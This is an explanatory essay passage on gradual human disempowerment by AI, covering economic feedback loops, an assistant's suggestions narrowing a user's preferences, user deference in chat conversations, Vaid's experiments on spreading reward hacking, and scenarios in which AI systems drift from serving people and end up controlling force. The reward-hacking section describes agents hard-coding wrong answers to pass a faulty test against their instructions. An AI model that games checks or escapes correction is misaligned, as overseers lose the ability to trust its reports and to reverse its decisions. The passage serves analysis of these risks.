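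As the same thing happens across the economy, the state's income changes. Suppose taxes on wages once supplied 60% of government revenue and now supply 5%. A month-long strike by half of all workers would once have cost the government 30% of that month's revenue, but now it would cost 2.5%. Ministers pay more attention to the companies that provide the other 95% of revenue. The army's supply lorries also drive themselves, so a government that wants to send troops against protesters doesn't need drivers willing to take them.

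The former drivers get much of their news, entertainment and company from AI systems that compete for their attention. The haulage companies can pay to promote the view that the change was natural and fair. In the past, a culture that left people unable to work would also have damaged the economy it depended on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this constraint disappears once the economy no longer needs human workers, so ideas that are bad for people could thrive.

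Each change removes a remedy for the others. The drivers could ask for a tax on driverless lorries, but the government relies on the companies that would pay it. They could vote for another party, but would have to persuade other voters through media that those companies help to fund. A boycott would have little effect, because the drivers have little money to withhold and every competitor has automated too.

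### Obedience without agency

No AI in this example has to disobey anyone. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, make a similar argument about individuals. They argue that doing what its user intends isn't enough to make an AI safe, because an AI that gives advice also shapes what people intend. The easiest way for an AI to satisfy people's preferences may be to make those preferences simpler and more predictable. People could still feel in control after losing it, because that feeling is unreliable.

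A small invented example shows how this could happen without any manipulation. Someone has a 51% chance of choosing to spend a free evening at home and a 49% chance of going out with friends. Their AI assistant suggests whatever they are most likely to want, so it suggests staying in. Suppose that each suggestion closes 1% of the gap between the current chance and certainty. After *n* suggestions, the chance of staying in is

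1 − 0.49 × 0.99ⁿ

which is 82% after 100 evenings and 98% after 300. The assistant was right about the person's wishes every time, and it turned a slight preference into a way of life.

In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, truthful AIs that never coerced anyone changed human values drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the result shows that the effect is possible but is weak evidence of how strong it would be in real life. The researchers suggest fixed limits on how far an AI may influence values, and want AIs to treat preserving human agency as a separate goal. However, fixed limits would also restrict an AI that was helping someone break a bad habit.

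People can also keep their goals and become less able to reach them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures this loss as

*D* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(now)]

where *V*(alone) is what the person could have achieved from the start with no adviser, and E[*V*(now)] is what they can expect from their present position, judged by their original goals. Good advice lowers *D*. But under the paper's assumptions, the more influence the adviser gains, the less the person could secure by ignoring it.

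People could also gradually lose control of whole institutions. In one scenario circulated among AI safety researchers, AI and robots go from producing a tenth of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire because their work is worth little, and they leave the decisions to AI while keeping titles such as minister or director. The AIs are happy to serve them at first, but competition and cultural change shift the AIs' values until they decide to follow other rules.

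This scenario can happen without deception, but only if the drift goes uncorrected. AIs that wanted to keep serving people would have reason to resist the drift, but fierce competition could make the necessary checks seem too expensive.

### How often people already defer

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost judgment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. AI classifiers rated the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment with the AI's, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values.

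The risk of false beliefs was the most common of these at the severe level, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges and apparently sent them with little or no change. Others regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

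Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to conversations in general. A company that trained its models on such ratings could make the problem worse, as we would expect from Christiano's argument about measurable goals. Conversations with these risks became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but one possible reason is that the mix of people who give feedback changed.

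The study is the best measurement so far of people deferring to AI, but it covers only single conversations with one company's product. People can follow good advice without losing control, so figures for AI use don't show whether they have lost it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of people who use AI to write all their code and may have more control over what they build than they had before.

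Two of the study's four authors, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how individual deference could affect institutions. People who work with AI may outcompete those who work alone, even if the AI-assisted work reflects its users' values less well. Important work would then go to the people who defer the most.

### How cheating becomes normal

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides evidence about AI systems working in groups, from 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. A typical cheat was code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it required.

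When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

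Catching cheats often failed to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked much better before the cheat was recorded as accepted. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

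Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Over three further rounds, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30%.

These results support the idea that a group of AIs can develop bad norms that tests of single agents would miss. The agents may have treated the acceptance of a cheat as permission, or they may just have found a working method in the record, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Both explanations are probably true, and both fit Christiano's worry about systems that optimise whatever a check can measure.

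The experiments don't show that such norms would last or spread to other kinds of work. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rule. In smaller experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

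Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that better training could prevent at least this kind of contagion. But the advantage may not be general. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### Would aligned AIs warn people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson thinks that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. If AI is truthful, leaders can ask it where their decisions are leading and learn when they are about to lose power. The leading states and AI companies are few enough that they could agree to change course. People would also understand the problem better as it developed and have powerful AI to help them respond.

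Davidson also doubts that AI would remain slightly misaligned for long. Companies would set millions of very fast AIs to work on alignment. If these were aligned well enough, they would improve the alignment of the next generation, which would do the same work even better. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the result would be closer to an ordinary takeover.

An accurate warning helps only if somebody wants to hear it and can act on it. Many AIs would work for organisations rather than individual citizens. A government's AI might agree that the state was becoming unresponsive but refuse to help anyone force a change. People have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades and still find it hard to act together. Users approved of conversations that could distort their judgment, which suggests that AIs would sell well if they left out unwelcome truths.

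Davidson builds a stronger version of the thesis, in which about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers. People who use slightly misaligned AIs get ahead, adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, and prefer AIs that play down the long-term danger. Those who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

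He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. AI might well make better decisions, but people keep meaningful control only if they can still take those decisions back.

### Ownership and votes

Davidson's main economic objection is that people would still own the machines. If AI replaced every worker, people would no longer earn wages, but the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs earned wages, companies could quickly make more AIs, which might push those wages down to the cost of running an AI. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, likewise argues that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

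These rights protect people as long as courts, police and companies respect them. But most people own little capital, so they would depend on their votes just when governments needed their citizens less. Owners could also lose actual control of their capital if, like Christiano's investors, they couldn't tell what their advisers were doing.

Caution would keep shrinking careful owners' share of wealth if it slowed their growth every year, but a one-time cost would reduce that share only once. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One lets AIs run everything and grows its wealth by 10% a year, while the other has people check the AIs' decisions and grows its wealth by 8%. The careful group's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 29% after 50 years and to 2.5% after 200. If caution instead costs that group a tenth of its wealth once, and both then grow equally fast, its share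 stays at about 47%.

Critics of the thesis expect something like the one-off cost, because an aligned AI could compete as hard as any other and still let its owners decide how to use the gains. Defenders expect a lasting cost, because people need hours or weeks to make decisions that AIs could make in seconds, and because making sure an AI was aligned would remain expensive.

Even a lasting cost doesn't explain how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would all lose power to AIs that obeyed them. Davidson guesses that everybody losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Defenders reply that presidents and chief executives already serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them. This is partly true, but leaders can usually still change course when their own survival is at stake.

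The case that most people could lose control without misaligned AI is therefore much stronger than the case that everyone could. The difference may hardly matter to anyone outside the small group in charge.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. A war, a financial crisis or a popular revolt might stop the loss of control while people could still recover. But Christiano expects automated systems to fail together during this kind of crisis, so it might also make the loss of control complete.

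### When the loss becomes irreversible

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people will never have a realistic way to regain their lost influence. By this standard, the lorry drivers' country could fail some of the four tests of control for years and still recover.

Early on, people would probably lose the ability to understand why the AI organised freight as it did. They could no longer refuse its services once the last company with human drivers closed. A government could still restore both abilities by demanding explanations or paying for a human-run service. People would lose the ability to correct the system when such orders no longer had any effect, perhaps because officials depended on the same AI systems to draft and enforce them.

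Shulman's point about force then becomes decisive. People can probably still reverse the change while they control the army and the police, though doing so might cause terrible harm. If AI systems control both, people can reverse only what those systems allow. The loss could become permanent even before that if people could no longer feed themselves without the systems they wanted to switch off.

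*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline so subtly that no one would notice until people had already given up their authority.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend tracking how many people belong to decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. On a committee of five that decides by majority, people can still settle a question by themselves if AI systems hold two seats, but not if AI systems hold three, although gaining the third seat looks like no bigger a change than gaining the first or second. Counting seats could also miss a loss of human control, because a person who always follows an AI's advice adds nothing to that control.

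Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do the work. For example, a government could switch off one region's freight AI for a week and see whether people could cope. It might be able to retrain drivers within months, but warehouses and timetables designed for machines could be much harder to run by hand. If officials didn't dare run the test because too many shops would run out of food, people would already have lost the practical ability to reverse the change, though they might still have time to rebuild that ability.
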